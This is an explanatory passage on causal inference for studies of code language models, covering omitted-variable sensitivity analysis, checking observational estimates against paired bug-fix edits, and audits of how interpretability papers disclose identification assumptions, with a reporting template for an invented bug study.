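For sensitivity analysis with linear regression, researchers often use a formula that Cinelli and Hazlett derived in 2020, which *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) applies to mediation. The size of the bias from a hidden confounder U is

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_T / (1 − R²_T)) × s_Y / s_T

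The quantities are

- R²_T, the share of the variation in treatment that U explains after adjustment for the measured confounders
- R²_Y, the share of the variation in the outcome that U explains after adjustment for the treatment and measured confounders
- s_T and s_Y, the standard deviations of the treatment and outcome that remain after the same adjustments, without U.

Suppose half of the methods of each length are buggy, so s_T is 0.5, and that s_Y is also 0.5. Vague names occur in 60% of buggy methods and 20% of bug-free ones, and raise the loss by 0.50. They then explain 1/6 of the remaining variation in treatment and 1/5 of the remaining variation in loss, so the bias is

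√(1/5 × 1/6 / (5/6)) × 0.5 / 0.5 = √0.04 = 0.20

This accounts for the whole gap between the estimate of 0.25 and the true effect of 0.05.

Researchers usually don't know the two shares, but they can set them equal and solve for the value that would reduce the estimate to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett call this the robustness value. It is 22% for an estimate of 0.25 and, with the same standard deviations, only 2% for an estimate of 0.02. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that a confounder that explains less than this share of one variable must explain more of the other to reduce the estimate to zero.

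The same paper adapts the method to treatments assigned to whole groups, using each group's mean outcome. This version would suit a study of naming conventions that differ between repositories.

A robustness value of 22% is reassuring only if no plausible confounder is that strong. *Challenges in Statistics* notes that robustness metrics usually require direct judgments about how large the bias could be. Researchers often compare the hidden confounder with measured ones, for example by asking whether it could be twice as strong as length. But *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that the bias from measured variables needn't be informative about the bias from unmeasured ones. The data can't determine the size of this bias either. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that they can't even refute the assumption that it is zero.

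### Checking found code against paired edits

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues explain that researchers have no ground-truth data for evaluating observational causal estimates. Researchers studying a frozen code model can often produce this data by running the model on paired edits of a sample of the corpus.

Suppose the estimate of 0.25 comes from 2,500 methods and has a standard error of 0.02. The researcher takes a random sample of the buggy methods, repairs only the bug in each, and scores the later tokens that both versions share. If the mean difference in score between versions is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, the two estimates differ by 0.20, about nine standard errors.

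The comparison is fair only if both analyses have the same estimand, which requires the same model, scored tokens and mix of bugs. Repairing found bugs gives the effect on the treated, so the analysis of found code should estimate that effect too. Inserting reversed operators into clean methods would change both the population and the kind of bug.

The edits themselves could be the cause if the repairs also change something else, such as the names. The negative control helps distinguish these explanations. A difference of 0.20 on the tokens before the bug can't come from the edits, because that comparison uses only unedited code.

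The researcher can then look for a better adjustment set. If adjusting for names as well as length gives 0.05 in the found code, this supports using the same adjustment for similar methods that are hard to edit. It's best to check the new set on a second sample of edits, because trying many sets may turn up one that matches the first sample by chance.

Palacio and colleagues' bug dataset already pairs buggy methods with their fixes. They could easily have checked whether propensity score matching gave a sensible answer by comparing its estimate with the mean difference within pairs.

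### How well papers disclose their assumptions

Two 2026 papers examine causal claims in interpretability research, which tries to explain how models produce their outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers that explain models through their internal parts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. The other four didn't state them. None of the ten included a test that could have falsified an assumption, but three had some sensitivity analysis.

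Lin and Liu's main complaint is that researchers use validation metrics in place of identification assumptions. Five of the papers did this fully and three partially. In activation patching, for example, a large change in output is evidence that the intervention had an effect, but the effect may have gone through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which activating a different direction in the same part of the network produced the same change in behaviour.

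The audit is small, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so it can't establish how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. These would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds little. The two coders also agreed poorly on how well the papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

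Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims in 50 papers, and the methods behind them, as associational, interventional or counterfactual. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. For instance, a paper might say that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment measured only the average effect of changing that component. The count depends on how the annotators interpreted such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

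The same care with wording helps in studies of code. "Reversing an operator raised this model's mean loss by 0.05" describes the effect of an intervention, whereas "The model doesn't understand operators" is a claim about a mechanism, which the experiment doesn't identify.

### Objections to disclosure

Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the identification strategy and list its assumptions. For each core assumption, they ask for a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what evidence would count against it. They also want papers to explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

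Listing untestable assumptions is useful because an assumption that is untestable in one study may be testable in another. For example, researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, often assume that there is one correct set of features. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Readers could have judged the earlier papers' claims better if those papers had stated the assumption.

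Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure could become boilerplate. doCode shows how easily this can happen. It includes a validation step, and Palacio and colleagues report that all seven graphs passed, but the simplest graphs couldn't have failed. Palacio and colleagues would have exposed this problem if they had been required to name a possible result that would count against each assumption.

Others argue that interpretability is engineering, so methods only need to work. Lin and Liu reply that their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires further assumptions. For example, a company can test whether removing comments helps on its current requests by removing them from a random half of those requests. To apply the result to a new model or another company's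 code, it needs more assumptions.

### A reporting template

The table fills in a short report for the invented study of bugs and vague names.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal: programmers' bugs raise this model's loss on the code that follows them |
| Causal estimand | E[Y(1) − Y(0) given T = 1], averaged over buggy methods in the corpus, for one release of the model |
| Treatment | T = 1 is the method as found; T = 0 is the same method with only the bug repaired |
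| Outcome | Mean loss, in nats, on tokens after the bug that appear in both versions |
| Identification | Paired edits; back-door adjustment for length in found code as a comparison |
| Exchangeability | Holds by design for the pairs; in found code, requires that length be the only confounder |
| Consistency | Each repair changes nothing except the bug; two programmers checked every repair |
| Positivity | Every sampled bug could be repaired; in found code, half the methods of each length are buggy |
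| No interference | Separate queries to frozen weights, with no memory |
| Checks | Loss before the bug differs by 0.20 in found code, where zero was expected |
| Sensitivity | A confounder explaining 22% of the remaining variation in both treatment and loss would reduce the found-code estimate to zero |
| Result | 0.05 from paired edits (standard error 0.01); 0.25 from found code, reported only as an association |
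| If an assumption fails | If the repairs also make the code more typical, the 0.05 includes that effect |

A study that uses only paired edits can leave out the comparison with found code and the sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders. It should cover consistency in more detail, preferably showing a few complete pairs so that readers can see exactly what changed.
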